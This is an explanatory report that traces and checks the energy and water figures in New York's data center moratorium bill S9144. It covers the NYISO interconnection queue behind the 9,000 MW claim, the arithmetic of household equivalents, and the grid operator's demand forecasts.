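# The energy and water figures in New York's data center moratorium bill S9144: sources, arithmetic and grid forecasts

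## The bill, its findings and the units needed to read them

Senate Bill S9144 was a proposal in the New York State Legislature to stop issuing permits for large data centers for at least three years. A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computer servers that store and process data for websites, businesses and artificial intelligence. The servers draw electricity day and night. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which many operators remove by evaporating water. The bill's supporters wanted the state to study this electricity and water use and write rules for it before approving more construction.

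State Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill on 6 February 2026, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced a companion bill, A10141, three days later. In December 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch had coordinated a call by more than 50 New York organizations for a halt to new data centers. The group published the sponsors' statements in *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026). Krueger said that the state was "completely unprepared" for the facilities on their way. Kelles argued that New York's environmental laws are strong, but that they work only if the state takes the time to understand the combined effects of many projects.

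The bill opens with ten legislative findings, which are statements of fact that a legislature adopts to explain why it is making a law. Findings impose no duties. Three of the ten quantify data centers' electricity and water use by comparing it with that of households. Those comparisons are hard to judge without knowing what the bill covered and what its units measure.

### What the bill would have done

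The original print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), applied the pause to any data center "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more". The threshold was based on the power a site could draw, even if it usually drew less. Krueger and Gonzalez's bill also treated adjoining sites under common control as a single data center, so a developer could not have avoided the pause by dividing a 60 MW campus into four 15 MW buildings.

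The bill would have barred state agencies and local governments from issuing new permits to site, build or start operating such a facility until two agencies had acted. The Department of Environmental Conservation had to issue regulations, and the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, had to issue orders on electricity and gas rates. Neither could do so until at least three years after the act took effect. Permits could resume 90 days after the department's regulations came out, provided the commission had also issued its orders. The pause would therefore have lasted at least three years and 90 days, and the bill set no upper limit. Food and Water Watch called it a three-year pause. *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, says "at least three years", which is closer to the text. DLA Piper also pointed out that existing permits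 would have stayed in force, but unfinished projects would have had to wait for any further permits they needed.

During the pause, the environmental department was to study data centers across the state and publish its results no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law. The study was to count existing data centers and active proposals and project future growth. It was also to cover data centers' electricity use, the sources of that electricity, and their effects on land, air pollution, noise and electronic waste. The department had to report separately how much water data centers use for cooling, how much they discharge back into the state's waters, and how much they lose to evaporation or otherwise fail to return. The bill allowed the department to base its growth projections solely on the data available when the law took effect, and to account for uncertainty in them.

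The study of rates was due sooner, within 18 months. In it, the Public Service Commission had to report how data centers affect electricity and gas rates for homes, businesses and industry, and whether the state should create a separate class of customer for them. The commission's later orders were to make data centers pay the full cost of serving them, including any new power plants and transmission lines.

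The department also had to consult the "federally designated bulk system operator" for the environmental study. That operator is the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the nonprofit that runs the state's high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity market. NYISO also forecasts the state's electricity demand and keeps the interconnection queue, a public list of projects that have asked it to study their connection to the grid.

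### The wording and scope of findings 2, 3 and 8

In Finding 3, Krueger and Gonzalez wrote that data center electricity usage in New York "has been projected to increase by more ...", which they described as "approximately double the electricity use of all New York households combined". They did not say who made the projection, what year it runs to or what level the increase starts from. "Projected" is also too strong a word, since the 9,000 MW figure comes from developers' requests to connect to the grid, which are not a forecast.

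Finding 2 is about the whole country. It cites a "projected tripling of data centers across the nation in the next five years" and concludes that data centers would then be "consuming more electricity than 28 million households". The tripling could refer to the number of buildings or to computing capacity, which are different measures because one building may draw 20 MW and another several hundred. It is also unclear whether the 28 million households correspond to data centers' total electricity use after the tripling or only to the growth.

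Finding 8 applies the same "nationwide" tripling to water. The sponsors wrote that for server cooling alone, the growth would require the "equivalent water usage of 18.5 million households", this time without giving a period. The reference to cooling suggests that they meant water used at the data centers, not the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. "Usage" could mean water withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or water consumption, which is the part not returned to it. The sponsors did not specify which they meant, although the bill's instructions for the environmental study distinguish between these quantities.

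Readers can easily miss the change in scope, because the bill is about New York and its New York figure comes directly after one national figure and a few paragraphs before the other. The number of households in the state is a useful check. *Proposed data centers in New York would use significant energy*, a PolitiFact fact-check by Amendola and Lombardi (2026), puts it at 7.8 million. The 18.5 million households in finding 8 are more than twice that number, and the 28 million in finding 2 are more than three and a half times it. Neither finding gives New York's share, and none of the ten findings gives a quantity of water for the state.

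The sponsors cited no source for any of the three figures. Of the ten findings, only finding 7 cites a source, a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale electricity prices near data centers. Leaving out sources is not unusual in legislation, but anyone who wants to check the 9,000 MW, the 28 million or the 18.5 million first has to find out where the number came from.

### The amended print

The figures are the same in every version of the bill. The Senate later reprinted it as 9144-A, under the same title, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), and all ten findings, including 2, 3 and 8, are word for word the same in both prints. Kelles's bill had the same findings when she introduced it (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law*, 2026), and the New York State Assembly's *A10141 Summary* lists her amended version as identical to the Senate's.

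The changes came in the operative parts. The original print called for a "generic environmental impact statement", a formal document under the state's environmental review law. The amended print called for an "environmental impact report" instead and dropped the reference to that law. A ban on "new permits of any kind" became a ban on any permit, certificate, license or other approval, except to renew or modify one a developer already held. The senators added the Department of Health to the agencies the environmental department had to consult. They also extended the study to effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles of a data center, and applied the rate provisions to the Long Island Power Authority. The number of Senate sponsors rose from two to 17.

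### Power, energy and household equivalents

Finding 3 gives an amount in megawatts and compares it with what households use, which most people know from an electricity bill in kilowatt-hours. These units measure different things. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), and since a year has 8,760 hours, one that draws 100 MW all year uses

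100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh.

That is 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), or a little under 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh), a terawatt-hour being a billion kWh.

A data center's power demand varies with the work its servers are doing and with the weather, because cooling takes more electricity when it is hot. Its peak demand is the highest power it draws during a period, and its average demand is the energy it uses in that period divided by the number of hours. The load factor is the ratio of average to peak demand. The 876,000 MWh figure above is based on a load factor of 1. If the same data center peaked at 100 MW but averaged 80 MW, its load factor would be 0.8 and it would use 700,800 MWh in the year.

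The grid needs enough power plants and wires to meet peak demand, even if the peak lasts only a few hours, while the fuel that power plants burn over a year depends on average demand. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told Amendola and Lombardi that peak use is often the greater concern because it can strain the grid's capacity. They put New York's summer peak at roughly 30 GW. A 100 MW data center running at full power during that peak would add about a third of one percent to demand.

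A household equivalent expresses a quantity of energy as the number of homes that would use it. It is calculated by dividing that quantity by the use of one home, so the answer depends heavily on the figure chosen for one home. According to Amendola and Lombardi, Krueger's office used an average of 576 kWh a month for a New York household, or 6,912 kWh a year. The table below applies that figure to the 100 MW data center, alongside a round 10,000 kWh a year chosen only for comparison.

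| Load factor | Energy in a year | Homes at 6,912 kWh a year | Homes at 10,000 kWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 876,000 MWh | about 126,700 | 87,600 |
| 0.8 | 700,800 MWh | about 101,400 | about 70,100 |
| 0.6 | 525,600 MWh | about 76,000 | about 52,600 |

The data center has a peak of 100 MW in every row, but the number of homes falls by more than half from the top left to the bottom right of the household columns. A household equivalent is therefore hard to check without the load factor and the electricity use per home, and the sponsors gave neither in findings 2 and 3. Readers also can't convert the 18.5 million households in finding 8 to a volume of water without a figure for water use per household.

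The 9,000 MW in finding 3 equals the peak demand of 90 data centers like the one in the example. At that level all year, they would use about 79 TWh, and at a load factor of 0.8, about 63 TWh. Household demand also peaks, on summer evenings when many air conditioners run at once, so a fair comparison sets peak against peak or average against average. The result can vary widely with the assumptions. *New York's Data Center Crisis*, an April 2026 fact sheet from Food & Water Watch, which had campaigned for the bill, put the more than 9,000 MW that data centers were seeking at about 1.5 times the power consumption of all New York households. The bill's figure is "approximately double".

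S9144 did not pass in this form, but on 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order blocking construction of new large data centers for up to a year (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

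## The 9,000 megawatts: requests to connect to New York's grid

The figure of more than 9,000 MW in finding 3 traces back to NYISO's interconnection queue, though the link is only partly documented and the rest is inferred.

### Where the figure came from

On 5 March 2026, a month after the bill's introduction, Krueger and Kelles argued for it in an op-ed in Albany's *Times Union*, putting the demand from New York's proposed data centers at "9.5 gigawatts of electric load". When Amendola and Lombardi asked about the claim, Krueger's office referred them to a NYISO spreadsheet listing 35 proposed projects, which the fact-checkers describe as data centers, with a combined peak demand of about 9.5 GW. This doesn't strictly document the source of the bill's figure, which is older and slightly different. But the bill's figure probably comes from the same NYISO list, because Krueger put her name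 to both texts and both describe the new demand as "approximately double" what the state's households use.

The number may have reached the bill through the press. On 24 December 2025, French (2025) reported in *New York data center surge presents economic development conundrum*, an article for the energy news service E&E News, that large new users were seeking more than 12,000 MW in New York, with more than three-quarters of that for "potential AI data centers". Three-quarters of 12,000 MW is 9,000 MW, and Food and Water Watch cites the article for its statement that data centers are seeking more than 9,000 MW.

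The sponsors may have taken the figure from Food & Water Watch. The group uses the same wording, "more than 9,000", and presents the 18.5 million households in finding 8 as its own calculation, which suggests that the bill drew on its work. Power the Future, an advocacy group that opposes the moratorium campaign, alleges that Food & Water Watch wrote the bill. It quotes a Food & Water Watch organizer as telling *Wired* that the bill was "our idea", but that doesn't show that the group drafted the findings. The figure reflects developers' requests for power whether or not the sponsors got it from Food & Water Watch.

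### How a project gets into the queue

NYISO's *Load Interconnection Projects System Impact Study (SIS) Procedure* (2025) requires a developer to apply if its project would draw more than 10 MW from a line of 115 kilovolts or above, or at least 80 MW from a lower-voltage line. The rule also covers existing customers who want more power. Smaller projects deal only with the local utility and do not appear in NYISO's interconnection queue. S9144's threshold was 20 MW, so the moratorium would have covered a 50 MW data center on a lower-voltage line, even though NYISO's total would not have included it.

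NYISO advises developers to talk first to the utility that owns the nearby lines and agree on a likely connection point. Developers then submit a short application through an online portal, consisting of a form and a simple diagram of the proposed connection. NYISO then schedules a call about the project, usually within two weeks of judging the application complete.

Later, before NYISO finalizes the scope of its study, the developer has to provide more detail, including whether the site will be a data center, a factory or something else, how its demand will vary over the day and the seasons, and how quickly it will build up to full power. The developer also has to state whether the site would cut its demand when the grid is under strain. According to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) by NYISO's market monitoring unit (MMU), most large loads in the queue do not intend to cut demand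 at those times or to build their own power plants.

The developer must sign a study agreement and pay a $150,000 deposit before the study starts. NYISO refunds the difference if the study costs less and bills the developer for the rest if it costs more. The deposit is the same regardless of project size, so it comes to $150 per megawatt for a 1,000 MW request. By comparison, Food & Water Watch's *6 Reasons Why New York Must Say “NO” to Data Centers* (2026) puts the price of one 500 MW data center project at $19 billion.

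NYISO's system impact study tests how the project would affect the grid's reliability. Engineers add the project, sometimes together with others nearby, to a model of the grid NYISO expects in five years. If the model shows a problem, they look for changes to the grid or the project that would solve it, but they do not estimate the cost of those changes. NYISO conservatively estimates that this stage takes nine months. The study does not cover whether New York will have enough power plants to supply all the queued projects together, an omission that NYISO MMU criticizes.

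NYISO calls the study's result "informational and non-binding", and *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*, by two of its managers (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026), still described it that way in July 2026. NYISO's role ends once the developer has paid for the study. To continue, the developer must complete a facilities study with the utility, which examines the cost and construction time of any upgrades, and then sign an interconnection agreement with the utility. Larger payments are due at this stage. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, asks for about 10 percent of the total project cost before it starts engineering and design.

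A developer in the queue can therefore pay for the study, read the results and withdraw without building anything or buying any electricity.

### Why "projected" is the wrong word

The sum of the requests in the queue doesn't account for how many of the projects developers will finish, when they will open or how much of the requested power they will use. A forecaster would have to estimate all three to make a projection from the queue.

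Three days before Krueger and Gonzalez introduced the bill, NYISO's manager of reliability studies gave a presentation titled *Load Interconnection Process* (Stuart, 2026). It listed among the uncertainties whether a queued project would ever enter service, how fast its demand would rise and how long it would stay in operation. NYISO MMU says that NYISO has "no way of predicting" how many queued projects developers will complete. NYISO forecasts demand from large loads separately, and its forecasts are far below the queue total.

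The total also combines projects planned for different years. The New York State Reliability Council, which sets reliability rules for the state's grid, receives a monthly report listing every large load in the queue. In the list for the end of 2025, developers' target dates run from December 2024 to January 2040, and three had already passed (NYSRC, 2026). The sum of these entries is what demand would be if every project were complete and drawing its full requested power at the same time.

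Finding 3 in the New York State Senate print also refers to an increase in "electricity usage", but the queue records the peak demand that each developer requests. Average use would be lower, especially in the first years, while a data center fills up with servers.

Food & Water Watch's verb, "seeking", is accurate. Finding 3 would have been right on this point if the sponsors had written that developers were seeking to connect data centers with a combined peak demand of more than 9,000 MW. That wording would still have been right in May, when the total was higher.

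### The growth of the queue

The sponsors were right that requests had risen quickly. NYISO counted six large loads in the queue in 2022 and 29 in July 2025. Regional Plan Association, a nonprofit that studies planning in the New York region, cites NYISO's annual *Power Trends* report for a count of 51 in May 2026. The latest list used here has 53 entries. NYSRC (2026) dates it to 31 May 2026, although a few entries show updates from the end of June.

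These counts include all large loads, meaning any single very big user of electricity, so they cover chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and other industrial sites as well as data centers. Separate figures for data centers exist for only some dates and are in their own column of the table.

| Date | All large loads: entries | All large loads: requested MW | Data centers alone: requested MW |
|---|---|---|---|
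| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 | No separate figure |
| July 2025 | 29 | Nearly 6,055 | No separate figure |
| End of November 2025 | 46 | About 12,576 | More than 9,000, from French's article of 24 December |
| End of December 2025 | 48 | 11,946 | No separate figure |
| March 2026 | No count given | Over 12,000 | About 9,500 in 35 projects, from the spreadsheet behind the 5 March op-ed |
| May 2026 (*Power Trends*) | 51 | 12,670 | About 11,000, from a later version of the spreadsheet |
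| 31 May 2026 | 53 | 13,949 | No separate figure |

The November entries are the December figures adjusted for the monthly change that NYSRC reports. The data center figures and the totals beside them come from different publications, and their dates match only roughly.

Requested power nearly doubled between July and December 2025. NYISO MMU found that developers filed applications for over 8 GW in 2025 alone. The total was still close to its year-end level in February, when the New York Public Service Commission (2026) put it at 11.9 GW in an order issued six days after the bill came out. If the op-ed's 9.5 GW describes the same period, data centers made up about 80 percent of the total.

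An exact split is hard to reconstruct because the lists have no column for the type of project. Some entries are plainly not data centers. Two for Micron's planned chip factories near Syracuse total 1,056 MW, and smaller ones are for a wastewater plant and a state health laboratory. But the largest entry, at 1,935 MW, is called "St. Lawrence Infrastructure 2", and the name doesn't show what type of project it is.

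That entry and "St. Lawrence Infrastructure 1" entered the queue on the same day in September 2025. Together they account for 2,795 MW, or 23 percent of the year-end total. Eleven entries in St. Lawrence County, on the Canadian border, made up 42 percent. *Data center developers descend on upstate New York* (French, 2025) attributes the rush upstate to closed coal plants, old factory sites and relatively cheap power. Because a few requests make up so much of the total, one developer's change of plans can change it by hundreds of megawatts.

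The number of entries may also exceed the number of separate projects. Three requests named "Arsenal Data Site", for 233, 233 and 467 MW, have the same filing date and would connect to the same line, so they may be phases of one campus. A developer can also apply for the same project in several places, which would count it more than once.

New applications account for only about half of the growth in early 2026. Between the 31 December and 31 May lists, six new entries added 1,110 MW and one entry of 90 MW disappeared. The other 983 MW of the increase is the net result of changes to existing requests. For example, North East Data, a project near Niagara Falls, went from 56 MW to 500 MW. The queue lists requests to use New York's grid, so it can include projects outside the state. One of the new entries is a 400 MW data center in Clearfield County, Pennsylvania, that would connect to a New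 York utility's line.

### Why the totals from December 2025 differ

Sources from that month give three different totals. On 15 December, Bloomberg Law's *New York Utility Says Queue for Large Power Users Has Tripled* (2025) quoted an estimate of 10 GW from Sally Librera, the president of National Grid New York, who cited NYISO. On 24 December, French reported more than 12,000 MW. The year-end list totaled 11,946 MW.

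The last two differ mostly because of their dates. NYISO published its end-of-December list on 20 January, so a reporter writing on 24 December would probably have had the end-of-November list. NYSRC reports that the total fell by 630 MW during December even though the number of entries rose by two. That puts the November total at about 12,576 MW, which fits French's "more than 12,000". The only two applications on the list with December filing dates totaled 135 MW, so existing requests must have shrunk by about 765 MW.

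French's share for data centers also fits. Three-quarters of 12,576 MW is 9,432 MW, close to the 9.5 GW that Krueger's office later took from NYISO's spreadsheet.

Librera's 10 GW, which referred to requests over the next five years, is harder to trace. It more likely came from an older count than from leaving out projects with later target dates. The year-end entries that developers had filed by the end of September add up to about 10,300 MW, so a total from early autumn would have been near 10 GW. This is only a rough check, because some developers later changed the size of their requests. Leaving out later projects would barely change the total, since the year-end list had only one entry dated after 2030, for 90 MW, and one with no date, for 120 MW.

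None of the three figures covers only data centers. The 12,000 MW includes factories and other users, so a reader who compares it with the bill's 9,000 MW might wrongly conclude that the sponsors understated demand.

### Three requests as examples

The projects behind the total differ a great deal in how far along they are and in what the developer is asking for.

The Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) is an industrial site in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester, where Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500 MW data center. The queue has two requests for the park as a whole, neither of them for 500 MW. The first, from September 2016, is for 300 MW. The second, from December 2022, is for an increase, which NYSRC listed at 300 MW at the end of 2025 and now lists at 600 MW. This brings the park's total to 900 MW.

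The data center plan is much newer than either application. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026), reports that Genesee County's board approved an earlier version in March 2025, planned at 900,000 square feet and 270 MW. A court decision stopped it in November, and the next month Stream proposed a 2.2-million-square-foot complex. Neither queue entry's name mentions Stream or a data center, so it is unclear how much of the 900 MW is for Stream and how much is for factories in the park.

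In July 2025, a developer asked to connect a 1,000 MW data center in East Fishkill, in Dutchess County north of New York City, with a target date of October 2028. The project is named "1 Gig Data Center East Fishkill, NY", and the year-end list divided it into two phases of 500 MW. At full power, the site would add more than 3 percent to the state's summer peak of roughly 30 GW. At a load factor of 0.8, it would use about 7 TWh a year. If the spreadsheet included this request, it accounts for more than a tenth of the 9.5 GW in the op-ed. In March 2026, another developer, or the same one under another name, asked to connect a 150 MW data center at an East Fishkill substation.

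Greenidge Generation has applied to expand its data center at Dresden, on Seneca Lake in Yates County, where it also has a power plant and has mined bitcoin. In December 2024 it requested 200 MW for a "data center project" due in October 2029. Its 2018 request for 60 MW is still in the queue, and the target date for that request moved from June 2025 to April 2030 between the year-end and May lists.

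## The comparison with all New York households

If developers built all 9,000 MW of data centers and ran them at full power day and night, the data centers would use about one and a half times as much electricity as all New York households. Finding 3 gives the ratio as "approximately double". Even the lower ratio is a maximum, because it compares the most power the data centers could draw with the average power that all households together draw.

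### The calculation from Krueger's office

Krueger's office explained its method to Amendola and Lombardi, who were checking the same claim in the March op-ed. The office started from the average use of a residential customer in New York, 576 kWh a month, and divided it by 744, the number of hours in a 31-day month. Rounded up, the result is an average demand of 0.8 kW per household. The office then multiplied this by the state's 7.8 million households:

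0.8 kW × 7,800,000 = 6,240,000 kW, or 6.24 GW.

That is a sound way to estimate average household demand. But the ratio from the office's own numbers is 9.5 divided by 6.24, or 1.52, not "approximately double". For the bill's 9,000 MW, the ratio is 1.44.

The rounding made these ratios slightly too low. Without it, average demand is 0.774 kW per household and 6.04 GW for the state, and the ratios rise to 1.57 and 1.49. Using a 31-day month raised the ratios by a smaller amount. With an average month of 730 hours, household demand would be 6.15 GW.

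None of this brings the ratio near 2. For 9,000 MW to be double household demand, that demand would have to average 4.5 GW, or about 421 kWh a month per household. That is 27 percent less than the office assumed.

### Federal figures for household use

Sales figures that the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects from utilities provide a check that doesn't depend on the office's assumptions about the average household. EIA's *2023 Total Electric Industry- Sales* lists sales of 50,113,258 MWh (50.1 TWh) to New York homes, an average of 5.72 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. EIA's *2022 Total Electric Industry- Sales* lists 52.2 TWh, an average of 5.96 GW.

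EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* lists 7,420,214 residential customers in New York, using an average of 571 kWh a month. Together they used 50.8 TWh over the year. EIA's *Revenue from Sales of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector* reports that New York homes paid $12,424 million for electricity in 2024, which would have bought nearly the same amount, 50.9 TWh, at the average price of 24.43 cents per kWh. Average demand over the leap year's 8,784 hours was about 5.79 GW.

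| Household figure | Average demand | 9,000 MW as a multiple | 9,500 MW as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's office, rounded | 6.24 GW | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Krueger's office, unrounded | 6.04 GW | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| EIA, 2022 | 5.96 GW | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| EIA, 2023 | 5.72 GW | 1.57 | 1.66 |
| EIA, 2024 | 5.79 GW | 1.55 | 1.64 |

The office's totals are higher than EIA's for 2024 mainly because it multiplied by 7.8 million households, while EIA counts 7.4 million customers. A customer is a billing account, and one account may cover several apartments that share a meter. EIA's sales also leave out electricity that homes use directly from their own solar panels. For both reasons, households probably use somewhat more electricity than EIA's sales figures, and a higher household figure would move the ratio further from 2.

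Food and Water Watch's ratio of about 1.5 is also based on EIA data for 2024. The group was campaigning for the bill, so it had no obvious reason to understate the ratio.

In a blog post later in April, however, Food & Water Watch compared the 9,000 MW with what "all New Yorkers consumed" and wrongly kept the figure of 1.5. That consumption includes electricity used by offices, shops, factories and trains as well as homes. EIA's *New York Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) puts total retail sales at 140.5 TWh, an average of 16 GW. Data centers drawing 9,000 MW all year would use 56 percent as much.

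### Peak demand and average demand

All the ratios so far have a second problem, which Gillingham, the Yale economist, pointed out to Amendola and Lombardi. The 9.5 GW is the data centers' peak demand, but the 6.24 GW is the households' average demand.

Gillingham instead compared the data centers' peak demand with that of households. Homes account for just over a third of electricity demand, and New York's summer peak is roughly 30 GW, so the residential part of that peak would be about 10 or 11 GW. On this basis, the proposed data centers would need somewhat less than households do. The 9.5 GW figure is 86 to 95 percent of the residential peak, and the bill's 9,000 MW is 82 to 90 percent. The 11 GW in the later version of the spreadsheet would be about equal to the residential peak.

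Published figures support both of Gillingham's inputs. Homes accounted for 36 percent of retail electricity sales in 2024, according to EIA. The 30 GW peak is a little low for a hot year, since NYISO (2025) lists a peak of 31,857 MW in June 2025 and a record of 33,956 MW. Thirty-six percent of the June 2025 peak is 11.5 GW.

The weak point in Gillingham's estimate is the assumption that homes have the same share of demand at the peak as over the whole year. Their share is probably larger on a hot evening, when air conditioners are running. The residential peak would then be higher than estimated, and data center demand would be smaller relative to it. For 9,000 MW to be double the residential peak, homes would have to account for only 4.5 GW of the 30 GW peak, or 15 percent.

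The other consistent method compares the average demand of the data centers with that of households, which requires a load factor for the data centers. The table uses EIA's 2024 average of 5.79 GW for households.

| Load factor | Average demand from 9,000 MW | Multiple of household use | Average demand from 9,500 MW | Multiple of household use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.0 GW | 1.55 | 9.5 GW | 1.64 |
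| 0.8 | 7.2 GW | 1.24 | 7.6 GW | 1.31 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 GW | 0.93 | 5.7 GW | 0.98 |

Using the office's unrounded 6.04 GW for households would lower every multiple by about 4 percent. A load factor can't be higher than 1, so 9,000 MW of data centers couldn't use twice as much electricity as the households, however they operate. At a load factor of about 0.64, the data centers and the households would use the same amount.

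In *Power Trends 2026* (2026), NYISO expects many large-load facilities to "operate continuously", which is a reason to prefer the upper rows. But a data center can run continuously and still draw much less power than the maximum its developer requested.

### The "Mostly False" ruling and the size of the increase

PolitiFact rated the op-ed's claim "Mostly False" on 7 May 2026, its rating for statements that contain some truth but ignore critical facts that would give a different impression. The op-ed used "approximately double" for 9.5 GW. Finding 3 of the bill uses the same words for a smaller number, so the objections apply slightly more strongly to the bill.

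Amendola and Lombardi were right about the ratio, but the rating could make the proposed demand seem modest. Gillingham told them that another 9.5 GW would be "enormous" and that the grid is "woefully unprepared" for it. The 9.5 GW would add nearly a third to a summer peak of 30 GW. At a load factor of 0.8, the data centers would use about 67 TWh a year, equal to 47 percent of the electricity sold in New York in 2024.

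### Where "double" may have come from

Data centers would need to draw about 12 GW continuously to use twice as much electricity as all New York households. The result is 11.6 GW with EIA's 2024 household figure and 12.1 GW with the office's unrounded one.

That is close to the 11,946 MW in the whole large-load queue at the end of 2025, about five weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. Someone may have calculated "double" for all large loads and later attached it to the smaller figure for data centers alone. French's December article gave both figures, which made them easy to mix up.

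The only evidence for this explanation is that the numbers match. Krueger's office did not mention a 12 GW total in the calculation it gave PolitiFact, which started from household use.

A unit error would lead to the same result. Mistaking 576 kWh a month for an average demand of 576 watts would give 4.49 GW for 7.8 million households, and 9,000 MW is almost exactly twice that. This match could also be a coincidence, or someone may simply have rounded 1.5 up to 2.

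### Why other household equivalents differ

At a rally in Albany in May, Gonzalez used a different comparison, saying that 48 data centers in the queue had demanded 11 GW, "the equivalent usage of 11 million households", according to Food & Water Watch's *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Rosemary Misdary, a reporter for the news site Gothamist, had earlier given the same figures and attributed the conversion to state grid operators. Misdary called the 48 "projects", which is a safer term because the 48 entries in the year-end queue included Micron's chip factories.

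The conversion uses a rule of thumb of 1,000 homes per megawatt, which amNewYork's *Wave of Big Tech's AI data centers are coming for New York* attributes to NYISO. The rule implies that a home draws 1 kW on average, or 730 kWh a month. That is 28 percent more than the 571 kWh a month that New York homes averaged in 2024, according to EIA. At that average, one megawatt supplied continuously would cover about 1,280 homes, and 11 GW about 14 million.

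Gonzalez's comparison is hard to reconcile with the finding in the bill she co-sponsored. At 1,000 homes per megawatt, 9,000 MW equals the use of 9 million households, or 1.15 times New York's 7.8 million. Even the 11 million households in her speech are only 1.4 times the state's total.

Different conversions also produce different numbers for the same project. Food and Water Watch equates a 500 MW data center, like the one Stream wants to build in Genesee County, with more than 600,000 New York households. ConstructConnect, a construction data company, puts that project's demand at more than half a million average upstate homes. Using EIA's statewide average, the equivalent is about 641,000 households. These figures could all be correct, since "more than" gives only a minimum and upstate homes may use a different amount of electricity than homes in the rest of the state.

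Conversions from outside New York usually give fewer homes per megawatt, because the average American home uses more electricity than the average home in the state. EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill- Residential* lists average use of 855 kWh a month for the country and 566 kWh for New York. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, a trade group for member-owned utilities, gives general readers a rule of thumb of 750 to 1,000 homes per megawatt (NRECA, 2025). The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, calculates that an "average megawatt", meaning a megawatt supplied in every hour of the year, serves about 796 homes that use an average of 11 MWh a year each.

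| Basis of the conversion | Homes per MW | Homes equivalent to 9,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average New York use in 2024 (EIA) | about 1,280 | about 11.5 million |
| Rule attributed to NYISO | about 1,000 | about 9 million |
| National rule of thumb (NRECA) | 750 to 1,000 | 6.8 to 9 million |
| Average use in the Northwest | about 796 | about 7.2 million |
| New York homes at the summer peak, from Gillingham's estimate | about 710 to 780 | 6.4 to 7 million |

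The 9,000 MW would match "approximately double" only if it equaled the use of 15.6 million New York households, or about 1,730 households per megawatt. The first four rows assume that the data centers draw the full 9,000 MW all year. At a load factor of 0.8, the 11.5 million homes in the first row would fall to about 9.2 million. The last row doesn't need this adjustment, because it compares the data centers' peak demand with household demand at the state's summer peak.

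## The grid operator's forecasts of data center demand

When Krueger and Gonzalez introduced their bill, NYISO's baseline forecast was that large loads of every kind, including chip factories and sites already running, would reach 2,567 MW in 2035. That is less than a third of the 9,000 MW in finding 3. NYISO raised its forecast in 2026 but still expected less than a quarter of the requested power to be in use by 2040. New York has little spare supply, so even that amount matters.

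### The forecasts in force in February 2026

NYISO publishes its demand forecasts every April in the Load and Capacity Data Report, which it calls the Gold Book. NYISO's *2025 Load & Capacity Data Report* (2025) was the current edition when the bill came out. It gives a baseline forecast, which is the demand NYISO expects, and a lower and a higher case that bound it. The cases differ in their assumptions about the economy, electric heating and electric vehicles as well as large loads.

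The table below covers only the large loads. It gives their demand at the time of the state's summer peak in megawatts and their annual electricity use in terawatt-hours.

| Year | Lower case, MW | Baseline, MW | Higher case, MW | Lower case, TWh | Baseline, TWh | Higher case, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 466 | 466 | 466 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2026 | 708 | 1,023 | 1,397 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
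| 2028 | 1,073 | 1,500 | 2,757 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| 2030 | 1,522 | 2,005 | 3,532 | 11.4 | 15.1 | 26.5 |
| 2035 | 2,018 | 2,567 | 4,302 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 31.8 |
| 2040 | 2,021 | 2,585 | 5,035 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 36.9 |

Finding 3 describes an increase, so it should be compared with growth above NYISO's starting level of 466 MW. In the baseline, large loads grow by 2,101 MW between 2025 and 2035, and the bill's figure is more than four times that. The higher case reaches 5,208 MW in 2043 and stays there until the forecast ends in 2055. None of the three cases reaches 9,000 MW in 30 years.

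Large loads in the table that peak at 2,567 MW and use 19.2 TWh a year have a load factor of about 0.85, and the other two cases give nearly the same result for 2035. At that load factor, the 9,000 MW of data centers would use about 1.3 times as much electricity as New York households did in 2024. The growth in NYISO's baseline, 15.5 TWh by 2035, is about 30 percent of that household use.

In November 2025, less than three months before the bill, NYISO published its 2025–2034 Comprehensive Reliability Plan, which it issues every other year. Electric Energy Online (2025) reported that the plan put the grid at an "inflection point" because of fast growth in large loads, aging power plants, and a lack of new plants that operators can call on when they need them. NYISO also questioned its reliance on a single forecast in the plan. According to Utility Dive, it concluded that it should "account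 for a wider range of plausible outcomes in reliability planning". NYISO therefore does not treat the baseline as a safe basis for planning, even though it is NYISO's best estimate.

The sponsors could have found both the forecast and the queue total in a 2025 NYISO slide presentation. NYISO gave the baseline as 2,567 MW, mentioned other scenarios above 4,000 MW, and put the requests in the queue at more than 11,000 MW.

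Their one good reason to doubt the 2025 forecast was its age. NYISO used information up to 15 March 2025, and developers filed many of the largest connection requests after that. For example, the baseline includes only 129 MW of large loads in 2035 for the zone that covers most of the Hudson Valley. Four months after the cutoff, a developer asked to connect the 1,000 MW data center in East Fishkill, in the same zone. The 2026 forecast is a better test of the bill's figure because NYISO made it after most of these requests had arrived.

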